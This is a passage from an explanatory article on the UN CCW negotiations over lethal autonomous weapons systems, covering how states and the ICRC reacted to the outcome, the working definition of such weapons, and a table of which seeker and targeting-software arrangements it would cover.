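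Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments are fair. After three years of work on elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", the experts must now at least recommend what that nature should be. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

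The ICRC also pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. They could support a treaty negotiated elsewhere, where one objection couldn't block it. Governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty outside the CCW in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Russia has already said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

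### Which systems would the rules cover?

The new talks concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and their closest thing to an agreed definition is the one from September. It covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by its human operator. Before the group adopted it, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function.

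He also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system finds members of it, the definition still covers the system. The table applies these explanations to the arrangements described earlier.

| Arrangement | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
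| A seeker that can only follow an object its operator has marked | Probably not | A person chose the object |
| A seeker that can search by class, but whose operator has marked an object | Probably | The definition depends on capability |
| A seeker sent to attack any launcher in an area | Yes | It chooses within a class |
| A seeker sent to find one approved launcher again | Unclear | A person chose the launcher, but the seeker may have to choose among several |
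| Off-board software whose proposals an officer approves | Probably not | A person chooses each target |
| Off-board software that assigns targets to drones by itself | Probably | The software and drones together choose and attack |

The second row could cover many modern weapons, including the Hornet if its equipment can detect and engage vehicles by itself. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition is far too broad, since debris from even a weapon that attacks only equipment can kill someone. But a broad definition prevents a state from avoiding the rules by describing an autonomous mode as secondary. It needn't burden crews who mark targets themselves, as long as the rules treat marking an object as exercising human judgement.

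For combined systems, who chooses the target may depend on what the seeker does when it can't find the approved launcher. If it aborts, people have chosen the target, but if it may attack another launcher instead, the seeker is choosing within a class of targets. The chair's explanation doesn't settle what happens when an approved formation of tanks scatters, because a seeker may not be able to tell which tanks belonged to it.

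The definition is also a poor guide to whether anyone has verified a target. Some delegations worried that including the word "identify" would narrow it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. If the definition covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, a token human contribution to one of those steps might exclude a system. An operator who accepts a square that the software has drawn around a distant vehicle has intervened, but may not be able to tell what the vehicle is.

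The same problem arises with off-board software. The June draft described a weapon together with "functionally integrated technological components", as Sari quotes it, which could cover software that sends targets straight to drones. The Maven Smart System would probably remain outside that description as long as an officer approves each target, however briefly. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. Otherwise, a treaty could limit how long a drone may search for a launcher but set no standard for reviewing thousands of targets proposed by software.
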